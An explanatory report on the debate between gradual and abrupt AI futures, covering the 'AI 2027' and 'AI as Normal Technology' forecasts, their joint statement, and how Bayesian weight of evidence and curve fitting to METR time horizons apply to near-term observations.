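# Why near-term evidence rarely separates gradual from abrupt AI futures

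## The two views and their shared forecast for the next few years

Researchers and forecasters disagree about how fast artificial intelligence (AI) will change the economy and everyday life. On the gradual view, the change will take decades, as it did with electricity, because people, firms and governments need that long to put a new technology to use. On the abrupt view, progress will accelerate sharply once AI systems can do the research that produces better ones, and the world will have a few years at most to adjust.

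The best-known statements of the two views, "AI 2027" for abrupt change and "AI as Normal Technology" for gradual change, both appeared in April 2025. The two groups of writers have argued in public ever since, but in November 2025 they jointly published a long list of what they all expected from the next few years. Neither side is surprised when a new model scores far higher than last year's, or when a large company that has bought AI tools cannot yet point to any gain, so the news seldom settles the argument.

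### The gradual view: a chain with a speed limit at every link

The founding text is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute and written by Arvind Narayanan, a professor of computer science at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, then a doctoral student there. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies and expect AI to transform society in a similar way, though the word "normal" has misled some readers. They reject the view that AI is something like a separate species, on its way to becoming a superintelligence that is better than people at everything.

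Narayanan and Kapoor base their case on the steps by which AI changes the economy. A laboratory invents a method, such as the large language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text to produce language. A company builds a product on it, such as an editor that writes part of a programmer's code. Some people start using the product. Finally, organisations rearrange their work around it and legislators adjust the rules. The economy doesn't change much until near the end of this process, and they think something slows every step.

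Researchers who develop new methods tend to herd around popular ideas. Narayanan and Kapoor, quoted in the AI Futures Project's critique *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, point out that AI researchers sidelined neural networks for decades. They also cite Johan Chu and James Evans, who analyzed over a billion citations and found that new ideas break through less easily in fields that publish more papers.

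Turning a method into a product takes reliability as well as capability. A self-driving car improves by much the same loop as AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess by playing against itself. Better technology allows more realistic practice, which yields better data for improving the technology. AlphaZero needed only hours, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because safety limited how much each round of practice could grow. Users then have to learn the product and, in high-stakes work, trust it. Epic, a medical software firm, had a sepsis prediction tool that seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alerts.

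Organisations and laws change last. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the slides of a World Bank talk, Narayanan compares this stage to the electrification of factories. He also matches each stage with its own kind of evidence: benchmarks for methods, studies of how much a product helps its users, surveys for early adoption, and economic statistics for the final adaptation. A benchmark score is therefore three stages removed from evidence about the economy. Narayanan argues that slow adoption also holds back invention, because AI has finished learning from the internet and now has to learn by doing.

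In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) predict that AI's effects will be slow even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. They therefore called it strange that readers warmed to their view after the disappointing launch of OpenAI's GPT-5, and added that a breakthrough announced tomorrow should not count against it either. They expected 2027 to look pretty much like 2025. They do make some testable predictions, for instance that AI will not meaningfully outdo trained people at forecasting elections. They also write in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI systems come to improve themselves.

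### The abrupt view: a loop through AI research

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) centres on that development. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, Eli Lifland is a forecaster, and Thomas Larsen is a former AI safety researcher. Their scenario follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, month by month as it focuses on AI that speeds up AI research and uses each model to help build the next.

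R&D uplift drives the story. It measures how many times faster AI research goes with AI assistance than without it, so an uplift of 1.5 means that one week with AI produces as much progress as a week and a half without it. OpenBrain reaches 1.5 in early 2026, 3 in January 2027 and 4 in March 2027, when it runs 200,000 copies of a system that codes better than any human. The gain is only fourfold because experiments still take time and computing power.

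The uplift applies only to better algorithms, which the authors estimate account for about half of AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power. If computing power grows at its old pace, an uplift of 1.5 speeds up overall progress by 25% (0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.25), and an uplift of 4 makes it 2.5 times as fast. An outsider would struggle to notice a 25% speedup.

In *Takeoff Forecast*, a companion to the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) forecast what happens after AI automates coding. They assume the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and computing power for training stays fixed. For each later milestone, they guess how long humans alone would need to reach it, then divide by the uplift from AI.

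| Milestone | R&D uplift | Time humans alone would need to reach the next milestone (median) | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | – | April 2028 |

Nineteen years of research separate the superhuman researcher from the superintelligent one. That research would take about nine months at a constant uplift of 25 and less than one month at 250. In the simulation, the uplift rises from 25 to 250 over this period, and the median dates for the two milestones are four months apart.

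The inputs are uncertain. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% interval for those 19 years runs from 2.3 to 380, and their interval for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100. In December 2025 they added a note that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment. The mechanism holds despite this uncertainty. Each advance raises the uplift, and a higher uplift brings the next advance sooner.

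The abrupt view does not require a literal jump. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that automation would enter AI development gradually, with no single discontinuous moment, and the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, agreed that "there are no discontinuities in our model". It compares the curve to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski. *AI 2027* illustrates the steepness with a thought experiment. Suppose the cost of training a model of a given quality has halved every year, and AI then makes this progress 100 times faster. The cost now halves every 3.65 days, for perhaps five to ten halvings over a few weeks, before diminishing returns flatten the curve. An engineer inside the company would see a smooth curve, while a parliament that takes up AI once a year would see a jump. The two camps therefore disagree about acceleration and its consequences,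 and smooth progress so far is not evidence about either.

### Three questions that get confused

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from conflating how fast AI capabilities grow, whether they speed up AI research itself, and how fast society absorbs them.

The two views differ little on near-term capabilities. Kapoor and Narayanan accept in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely. Kokotajlo and his co-authors based their forecast for 2025 and 2026 heavily on extending straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. They forecast faster progress only from 2027, when they expect AI to begin doing much of the research.

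The two views differ most on the feedback question. The AI Futures Project wrote in 2025 that it expected a self-improvement loop within two to ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor think that the field is nowhere near one and that even a working loop would run into obstacles outside the system that better technical design can't remove.

The most heated argument is over how quickly society adopts AI, though this matters less to the abrupt view than its critics tend to assume. The AI Futures Project disputes that adoption is slow, pointing to doctors and lawyers who consult chatbots without waiting for their institutions. But its scenario mainly requires adoption by the AI companies, the government and the military. Hospitals could take decades to adopt AI while one company used its own models to accelerate its AI research, at least until the results left the company. Slow productivity growth and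 brisk chatbot sales are therefore both weak evidence about whether such a research loop will happen.

Narayanan and Kapoor warn that mixing the two worldviews risks incoherence. They may have a point about the coming decades, but for the next few years, a mixture of fast capability gains, partial feedback and slow absorption is close to the forecast both sides wrote together.

### Benchmarks and time horizons

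This report often refers to benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks used to score AI systems. SWE-bench, for example, consists of real software problems to fix. ARC-AGI consists of puzzles, and in its third version games, that people can solve without special knowledge. A benchmark saturates when AI systems match or beat expert humans across its tasks, after which it can measure little further progress.

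Benchmarks have different scales, so a ten-point gain on one can't be compared with a ten-point gain on another. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, devised a common scale called the time horizon. Its staff collect tasks, mostly in software, and determine how long each takes a skilled person. They then run a model on the same tasks and plot its success rate against the human working time. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Its 80% horizon, the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is shorter.

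The hours in a time horizon measure how long a task takes a person. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes, but it will fail at about half of such tasks. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic marking, which much paid work lacks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put GPT-4, a 2023 model, at three and a half minutes. According to an earlier METR report, the horizon doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. *AI 2027* drew on that report and projected that, if the trend kept speeding up, by March 2027 models would reach tasks that take a person several years. How far such a short series can support a forecast is a separate statistical question.

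### The joint statement of November 2025

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, hosted a two-day workshop that Larsen, Kapoor and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini attended. The participants tried to find near-term disagreements that people on either side held strongly and were surprised when they could not. According to the blogger dkalish in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, Lifland had already conceded that Kapoor's forecast was plausible when the two debated in public that May. After the workshop, Carlini drafted a statement from his conversations with both camps, and Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen, Narayanan and Kapoor reworked it until they were satisfied that it represented their views. Asterisk published it as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

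The six define strong AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do virtually everything top humans can do, including learning and adapting to new situations, faster and more cheaply. They agree that until AI meets this definition, it is a normal technology. In that period, AI systems take over particular tasks and people move to others. When AI automates part of AI research, something else becomes the bottleneck, so research speeds up, though not dramatically. AI works mostly as a tool, without long stretches of autonomy, and spreads through the economy fairly gradually. All six, including Narayanan and Kapoor, also agree that if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the decade, the normal-technology view has failed or is no longer useful.

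All six thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI systems would saturate every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, the leading models of the time. They included SWE-bench and all three versions of ARC-AGI in this forecast, and thought a single system might manage it without special tuning for each test. They disagree about what this would mean. Narayanan and Kapoor consider these tests poor stand-ins for real jobs and expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. Their counterparts see a smaller gap between benchmarks and real jobs, and treat benchmarks of AI research engineering as important evidence of how close automated research is.

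At the same time, none of the six would be that surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI systems could not reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. A system can do well on average and still sometimes fail in ways a human travel agent would not. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen thought such failures would plausibly disappear within five years and probably within ten, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected this to take much longer.

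Finally, all six thought strong AGI probably would not arrive before 2029. They wrote that in early 2029 the world would probably still look basically as it did in 2025, with people doing most jobs and AI unable to discover new science independently. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland, who wrote *AI 2027*, agreed "only barely". Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035, all somewhat later than the dates they had given in April. The rest of the document covers policy. The six support outside audits, more technical expertise in government and monitoring for any secret intelligence explosion.

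The surprise at the workshop was genuine, but the wording of the shared forecast exaggerates the overlap between the two views. Almost no outcome could contradict "We believe it is possible" or "none of us would be that surprised." These phrases allow for a 2029 in which AI tops every exam, one in which it still cannot buy a plane ticket, or one in which both are true. The firmer forecasts, about autonomy, the pace of research, strong AGI and scientific discovery, could turn out to be wrong.

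### How the shared forecast stood in October 2026

The forecast about autonomy has held up worst. The May 2026 update to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, or two working days for a person, though METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. That same month, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues examined Google's claim that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. They raised many objections, including that the prompt ran to many thousands of lines and that Google released neither the code nor the logs. But they still counted the experiment as part of the mounting evidence that agents can work on certain kinds of tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. Neither camp considers this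 strong AGI, so AI has exceeded part of their shared description of "normal" without either side having to give up its view.

Benchmarks have saturated quickly, but the results are hard to interpret. When the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best leading model scored 0.5% on tasks that people can solve completely. In September the foundation reported, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, that OpenAI's newest model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's memory-management features. Whether the test is saturated depends on which score counts, and the 99.9% seems at odds with the idea of one system that needs no special fitting. SWE-bench Verified, a vetted subset of SWE-bench, had a different problem. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of its problems and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that reject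 correct solutions. The audit lends some support to Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about what such scores measure.

The prediction that partial automation would speed up research only moderately is holding, as far as outsiders can tell. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, though its own models made the ratings. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, scored GPT-5 at 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, against a trend that Epoch puts at 14 to 15, so any acceleration caused by AI was not yet clear in the index.

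Independent scientific discovery is the contested case. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can check, and warned that the rest could contain errors. If even a modest share of the manuscripts holds up, the forecast that AI would not discover new science by itself before 2029 has already failed for mathematics. In other fields, it is less clear that AI has worked independently. Anthropic said in September that Claude had helped to discover a novel enzyme system, but a group in Copenhagen told *The New York Times* that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. In a July 2026 paper on open-ended AI research, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written those papers rejected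 both results.

The deadline for the forecasts about dependable assistants and strong AGI is still more than two years away. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, but *Help Net Security* reported that over half of the system's successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed human intervention. The ARC Prize Foundation said it was not claiming that GPT-6 Astra is AGI, despite the 99.9% result. OpenAI's next target is a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028, about ten months before the date when all six authors expected the world to look basically the same.

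## Working out how much one observation favours either view

A result that fits the gradual and abrupt views equally well favours neither, so it is not enough to say, as commentators often do, that a new result "fits" one of them. The standard statistical calculation of how far an observation should move someone between two hypotheses uses three inputs: how likely the abrupt view seemed beforehand, how probable the observation was if the abrupt view is right, and how probable it was if the gradual view is right.

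### From prior odds to posterior odds

The calculation uses odds, which are the probability of a claim divided by the probability that it is false. Someone who puts 25% on the abrupt view and 75% on the gradual view has odds of 1 to 3 on the abrupt view. (This treats the two as the only options, which is a simplification.) The odds before an observation are the prior odds, and the odds after it are the posterior odds. Bayes's theorem links them:

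posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The likelihood ratio here is the probability of the observation under the abrupt view divided by its probability under the gradual view. A ratio above 1 favours the abrupt view, a ratio below 1 favours the gradual view, and a ratio of 1 leaves belief unchanged.

Suppose an observation has a probability of 60% under the abrupt view and 50% under the gradual view. The ratio of these probabilities is 0.6 ÷ 0.5 = 1.2. Someone who gives the abrupt view a 25% chance has prior odds of 1 to 3. Seeing the observation multiplies those odds by 1.2, which gives 0.4, or a belief of about 29%. If the observation fails to turn up, the ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8 and the belief drops from 25% to about 21%. An observation with a ratio of 10 would raise the belief from 25% to about 77%.

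Statisticians usually call the ratio a Bayes factor when each hypothesis covers many possible versions. Kass and Raftery (1995), in *Bayes Factors*, stress that the factor doesn't depend on the prior odds. Two people who start with very different odds on gradual and abrupt AI futures can therefore agree on how strongly a result favours either view, even though they end up with different beliefs.

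Adding is often easier than multiplying, so statisticians also use the logarithm of the ratio, which I. J. Good, in *Weight of Evidence* (1985), calls the weight of evidence. In base 2 the unit is the bit, so a ratio of 2 is one bit, a ratio of 1 is zero bits, and a ratio of one half is minus one bit. Good worked with Alan Turing in the Second World War, when codebreakers scored evidence in decibans. One deciban is a ratio of about 5 to 4, which Good thought was about the smallest weight of evidence that human judgment can perceive. The ratio of 1.2 is just below that.

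| Likelihood ratio | Weight of evidence in bits | A 25% belief becomes | Label used by Kass and Raftery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.26 | 29% | Not worth more than a bare mention |
| 2 | 1 | 40% | Not worth more than a bare mention |
| 10 | 3.3 | 77% | Positive |
| 50 | 5.6 | 94% | Strong |
| 200 | 7.6 | 99% | Very strong |

Turing's wartime paper *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* shows how to combine separate pieces of evidence. Turing asks whether a man died of heart failure, given three facts, including that he died in his bed and that his father had died of heart failure. The facts have likelihood ratios of about 2.7, 2.4 and 10, which multiply to about 64, so starting odds of 1 to 4 on heart failure become 16 to 1. Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the facts are independent under each theory, so it would not be valid for several benchmark scores from one new model,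 for example.

If an observation had a probability of 90% under both views, the ratio is 1 and the observation favours neither. People in the AI debate often miss this by stopping at "my view predicted this". An event can also support a view under which it was unlikely, if it was far less likely under the other view. An event with a probability of 30% under one view and 3% under the other favours the first by a factor of 10 when it happens.

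People can often judge the ratio of two probabilities without being able to judge the probabilities themselves, so putting numbers on all this may be less falsely precise than it seems. Good made this point about juries. The exact evidence in a trial is extremely improbable whether or not the accused is guilty, but a juror can still have a sensible opinion on how many times more probable it is if he did it. In the same way, someone can have a sensible opinion on how many times more probable a year of AI news is under one view than the other.

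### What an observation is worth before anyone makes it

A forecaster can also work out in advance how much a future observation is likely to help. For each possible result x, take the weight of evidence it would provide and multiply it by the probability of that result. Then add these up. If the abrupt view is right, the expected weight of evidence in its favour is:

expected information = Σ P(x | abrupt) × log₂ [ P(x | abrupt) ÷ P(x | gradual) ]

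If the gradual view is right, the two views swap places in the formula. Good credits Turing with pointing out in 1941 that this sum cannot be negative. It is zero only when every possible result has the same probability under both views.

The observation with probabilities of 60% and 50% provides 0.26 bits if it happens and minus 0.32 bits if it doesn't, so under the abrupt view its expected information is 0.6 × 0.26 − 0.4 × 0.32, or about 0.03 bits. A forecaster would need more than thirty independent observations of this kind to collect one bit on average. An observation with probabilities of 50% and 5% provides an average of about 1.2 bits if the abrupt view is right and 0.7 if the gradual view is right. An event that would strongly favour one view is still a weak test if it is unlikely under both. For example, an observation with probabilities of 10% and 1% has the same likelihood ratio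 of 10, but its expected information under the abrupt view is only about 0.2 bits, because even under that view it has a 90% chance of not happening.

These are averages, and single observations vary widely around them. Even if the abrupt view is right, the 60/50 observation will point to the gradual view 40% of the time. Strong evidence also varies. Good describes a test that favours the truth by a factor of about 40 on average, but has a one in six chance of giving a factor below about 2.5 and a one in 740 chance of favouring the false hypothesis by more than 100 to 1. *Using evidence to make decisions* (2020) argues that a spread comparable to the average is normal, and recommends checking the spread before basing an important decision on a Bayes factor.

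In November 2021 two researchers on AI risk, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, were arguing about whether AI would advance in a sudden leap or more continuously. Neither held the gradual view in the sense of "normal technology". They disagreed about how likely an AI was to reach gold-medal standard by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students. Yudkowsky gave this a probability of at least 16%. Christiano, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), gave 8% and set out in advance how each result would count. A gold medal would favour Yudkowsky's view by one bit, since 16 ÷ 8 = 2. No gold medal would favour Christiano's by only about an eighth of a bit, since 92 ÷ 84 is about 1.1. By the formula above, the expected information was 0.04 to 0.05 bits whichever of them was right.

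AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, and a prediction market on the question resolved to yes, which Christiano confirmed. Yudkowsky therefore won the bit staked on their bet, but it is less clear how much the result bears on their wider disagreement. Christiano had written that a gold medal might raise his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. But he also called the bet mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in. He thought it had little bearing on whether progress is continuous in crowded areas, because investment in automated theorem proving had been low. One commenter proposed a ratio of 1.05 instead of 2, and Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much.

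He had also looked with Yudkowsky for an outcome that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he too could make a surprising prediction. They found no clean disagreement that would resolve "before the end of days". The participants in the 2025 workshop at Georgetown had much the same problem.

### Why the ratio usually lands near 1

The gradual and abrupt views each have many versions, and predictions for next year can differ more between versions of the same view than between the two views. The probability of an observation under a view is the average of its probabilities under each version, using the weight each version had before the observation. Kass and Raftery state explicitly that one must take this average rather than use only the version that fits best.

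Suppose AI capabilities rise over the next year about as fast as they did over the last. In this invented example, someone who holds the gradual view had given 70% probability to steady gains that spread slowly into products, firms and habits, and 30% to a plateau in capabilities. Someone who holds the abrupt view had given 60% to progress that follows the trend for now and accelerates later, and 40% to progress that is already accelerating.

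| View | Version | Share of the view before | Probability of the observation | Share of the view after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | Steady gains, slow diffusion | 70% | 0.60 | 97% |
| Gradual | Capabilities plateau | 30% | 0.05 | 3% |
| Abrupt | Trend first, acceleration later | 60% | 0.60 | 82% |
| Abrupt | Already accelerating | 40% | 0.20 | 18% |

The observation has a probability of 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.435 under the gradual view and 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.44 under the abrupt view. The likelihood ratio is 1.01, so a 25% belief in the abrupt view stays at about 25%.

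Within the gradual view, though, the plateau version has fallen from 30% to about 3%, and within the abrupt view, the version with acceleration already under way has lost more than half its share. Evidence can eliminate versions of a view without shifting any belief from one view to the other. This probably explains some of the frustration in the debate. People who have watched plateau forecasts fail year after year feel that the sceptics have lost, while sceptics who never forecast a plateau feel that nothing has changed.

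The answer depends on the weights inside each family. Narayanan and Kapoor expect capabilities to keep rising, so a plateau may deserve much less than 30% of the weight within the gradual view. At 10%, the probability of the observation under the gradual view rises to 0.545, the ratio falls to 0.81, and steady progress becomes weak evidence for the gradual view. But the AI Futures Project expected the self-improvement loop to begin within two to ten years, so most versions of the abrupt view also include ordinary progress first. If the version with acceleration already under way also gets only 10% of the weight within the abrupt view, the ratio rises back to 1.03. The ratio is close to 1 because the versions each side takes most seriously make the same forecast for next year.

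The yes-or-no question is part of the problem in this example, because "off the trend" lumps together a slowdown and a speed-up, which favour opposite views. Suppose the plateau version gives a 90% probability to a slowdown and 5% to a speed-up, the accelerating version gives 5% and 75%, and the other two versions give 20% to each. A speed-up then favours the abrupt view by 2.7 to 1, and a slowdown favours the gradual view by 2.9 to 1. Separating the two raises the expected information from less than a ten-thousandth of a bit to about 0.4 bits, although the most likely result, progress on the trend, still changes nobody's view.

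The method used to average over versions of a hypothesis can matter as much as the evidence. *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) deals with process tracing, in which social scientists explain a single case by piecing together observations about it. In its worked example, the Bayes factor is 20.67 when every version of the rival hypothesis gets equal weight and 2.73 when the weights favour the rival as much as possible. On Kass and Raftery's scale, the same evidence is strong under the first weighting and not worth more than a bare mention under the second, so an honest analyst would report both numbers.

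### Where the scoring goes wrong

People often judge how well a view predicts an observation by considering only the view's most vivid version. In the invented case, someone starts with a 25% belief in the abrupt view. If they equate that view with acceleration already under way, and the gradual view with steady gains, they get a ratio of 0.2 ÷ 0.6 and lower their belief to 10%. If they equate the abrupt view with a delayed acceleration, and the gradual view with a plateau, they get 0.6 ÷ 0.05 and raise it to 80%. In fact, the observation should leave their belief at 25%.

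It is easy to make this mistake with *AI 2027* because its title names a year. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that nearly everyone on the team saw 2027 as one of the most likely single years for AI to automate all human work, which is a much weaker claim than expecting it then. He gave perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the specific goals that the scenario's AIs develop. He also pointed out that a writer can't just choose the most likely event for each month. If something wild has a 3% chance of happening each month, that method produces a story with no wild events, but the chance of at least one in three years is about two in three. According to Asterisk, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI when the scenario came out was 2028, and Larsen's and Lifland's were 2031, so all three thought that 2027 would more likely than not end without it. If the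 abrupt view as a whole gave strong AGI a 20% chance by the end of 2027 and the gradual view gave it 1%, its absence would have a ratio of 0.8 ÷ 0.99, which would lower a 25% belief in the abrupt view only to 21%.

Another mistake is to choose the probabilities after seeing the result. Kass and Raftery define the relevant quantity as the probability of the data "calculated before any data became available". In a November 2021 exchange with Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky brought up EfficientZero, a program that reportedly learned Atari video games very quickly. He wrote that this, if true, struck him as "straight-up falsifying Paul's view". He may have had a point, but he was judging his opponent's view after seeing the result. The Olympiad bet was better evidence because each man had given his own number beforehand. Writing the numbers down early also makes it harder to blame a failed forecast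 on an unstated background assumption, such as steady funding.

A single late judgment can outweigh all the other evidence. In the process-tracing example, treating one memo as extremely strong evidence, with a weight of 10, raises the Bayes factor from 20.67 to 2,337 and the worst-case figure from 2.73 to 143.3. The paper's remedy is to let readers who doubt the weight choose another and recalculate, which works only if the analyst has published the original weight.

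Vague forecasts are easy to confirm, but confirming them does little to favour either view. "AI will keep improving" might get 99% under the abrupt view and 97% under the gradual view, for a ratio of 1.02. Lifland recognised that a vague statement is more likely to be true, but he wanted the scenario to be specific. Loose wording can cause trouble even in a careful bet. On the prediction-market page *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano wrote that the largest confusion was between "end of 2025" and "before the 2025 IMO". When OpenAI announced its gold-medal result, one commenter thought that it did not yet count by the standards of the bet, though it seemed close to a win for Yudkowsky.

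Reports of events can be wrong, which weakens them as evidence. Suppose a capability has a 50% chance of appearing this year under the abrupt view and a 5% chance under the gradual view. A confirmed appearance would give a likelihood ratio of 10 in favour of the abrupt view. Now suppose evaluators announce the capability in 90% of cases where it is real and 20% of cases where it isn't, perhaps because the test has leaked into the training data. An announcement then has a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55 under the abrupt view and 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.235 under the gradual view. The likelihood ratio falls to about 2.3, so an announcement would raise a 25% belief in the abrupt view to 44%, instead of the 77% that a confirmed appearance would justify.

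A formula from Good limits how strong such evidence can be. When a test with known error rates supports a hypothesis, and nothing else is known, the Bayes factor is the chance of a correct positive divided by the chance of a false one. Here that is 0.9 ÷ 0.2, or 4.5, even if the capability were certain under one view and impossible under the other. False alarms account for nearly all of the reduction. If evaluators never raised one, the ratio would be back at 10, even though they still missed one real case in ten.

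## Fitting a growth curve to a short series of AI results

Both camps cite METR's series of time horizons, but they disagree about which curve to draw through it. The horizon could keep doubling at a steady rate, level off, or double faster and faster. These curves differ greatly by 2030, but for the first year or so they differ by less than METR's error bars.

Steady doubling over the next few years is consistent with both the gradual and the abrupt view, but a clearly shrinking doubling time would favour the abrupt view, and a clear levelling off would count against it.

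### Four curves and when they part

Exponential growth has a fixed doubling time. If H₀ is today's horizon and T is the doubling time, the horizon after t months is:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/T)

On a logarithmic scale, where every doubling takes up the same height, this is a straight line. A logistic curve has a ceiling, K:

H(t) = K ÷ (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

The constant k sets how fast the curve rises, and m is the inflection point, the time when the curve is steepest. At that time, the horizon is half the ceiling. Long before then, the curve is almost exactly exponential.

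In double-exponential growth, the growth rate itself grows exponentially:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(a(e^(bt) − 1))

This curve bends upwards even on a logarithmic scale, but it stays finite. A hyperbola does not:

H(t) = A ÷ (s − t)^q

The curve reaches infinity at time s, the singularity date. Some forecasters take this almost literally, since an AI that could do everything people can do would have no limit on the length of tasks it could complete. Others treat s as the date when the formula stops working.

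*AI 2027* describes superexponential growth differently, as a doubling time that shrinks by a fixed share with each doubling, but this also produces a hyperbola. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes r times as long as the one before, then n doublings take T(1 − rⁿ) ÷ (1 − r) months. With T = 4 and r = 0.9, any number of doublings takes less than 40 months, and the curve is H(t) = H₀ ÷ (1 − t/40)^6.6.

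The table shows each curve divided by an exponential that doubles every four months. The double exponential and the hyperbola start with the same growth rate and acceleration. In month 0, the logistic's matching exponential is at a tenth of the logistic's ceiling.

| Month | Exponential (start = 1) | Hyperbola ÷ exponential | Double exponential ÷ exponential | Logistic ÷ exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
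| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.91 |
| 6 | 2.8 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 0.78 |
| 12 | 8 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.56 |
| 18 | 23 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 0.31 |
| 24 | 64 | 6.5 | 3.5 | 0.14 |

In a January 2026 note for METR, a main author on its original paper wrote that the error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for recent models. After 12 months, the hyperbola is well inside that range. It reaches the edge after about 18 months and is far outside after 24.

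A logistic is harder to detect than the table suggests, because nobody knows its ceiling in advance. When the exponential has reached a tenth of that ceiling, the logistic is only 9% below it. At the inflection point, the logistic falls to half the exponential, and a factor-of-two error bar would be enough to tell them apart. METR doesn't fit logistics to its series for a related reason. The left side of a logistic looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

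If the errors are normally distributed on the logarithmic scale, the expected information from a measurement is the squared gap between two forecasts divided by twice the squared standard error. With factor-of-two error bars, one measurement for telling the hyperbola from the exponential gives about 0.005 bits if taken after 6 months, 0.4 bits after 12 months, and nearly 4 bits after 18 months.

Those figures apply to a forecaster who knows the exponential's doubling time. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a web page that tabulates METR's data file as of October 2026, puts the doubling time since 2023 at 129 days, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158. Allowing for that uncertainty reduces the value of a measurement to about 0.3 bits after 12 months and 1.9 bits after 18.

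### Errors in minutes and errors in doublings

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) made the best-known case for a plateau in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They fitted a logistic curve to METR's horizons for 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth is steepest, fell on 6 June 2025, so on this reading growth had already begun to slow. The mean squared error was 27 squared minutes for the logistic and 340 for METR's exponential, which makes a typical miss about 5 minutes for the logistic and 18 for the exponential.

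The comparison is unfair to METR's line because only the logistic was fitted on the scale used to judge both curves. METR fits its line to the logarithms of the horizons, so a miss by a factor of two counts the same for an early model as for a recent one. Ge and colleagues fitted their logistic to raw minutes and then judged both curves in raw minutes, where the last few models almost entirely determine the result. Missing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 173 minutes, by 20% adds about 1,200 squared minutes to the error, while missing GPT-4, at 5.4 minutes, by 100% adds 29.

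They concede much of this. They call the comparison "not fair" because the two fits minimise different errors, and they acknowledge testing both curves on the data used to fit them. Their logistic also has three adjustable numbers, one more than the exponential. They present the plateau as a plausible alternative to continued exponential growth. The version for ICML 2026, a large machine-learning conference, has a blunter title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but makes the same claim about the inflection and also calls for better ways to evaluate forecasts.

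METR had also fitted a logistic curve in its original paper and, according to Ge and colleagues, found an inflection point far in the future. The choice of scale and the eight months of extra data probably explain much of the difference.

A forum writer made the same mistake in 2025, but in favour of a singularity. The writer fitted a hyperbola to raw horizons and an exponential to their logarithms, then compared squared errors on the raw scale. The hyperbola's error was 0.21 and the exponential's was 1.29. Another user refitted the exponential on the raw scale, and its error fell to 0.11, about half the hyperbola's. The exponential also fitted better when both fits used logarithms. The first writer agreed and corrected the post.

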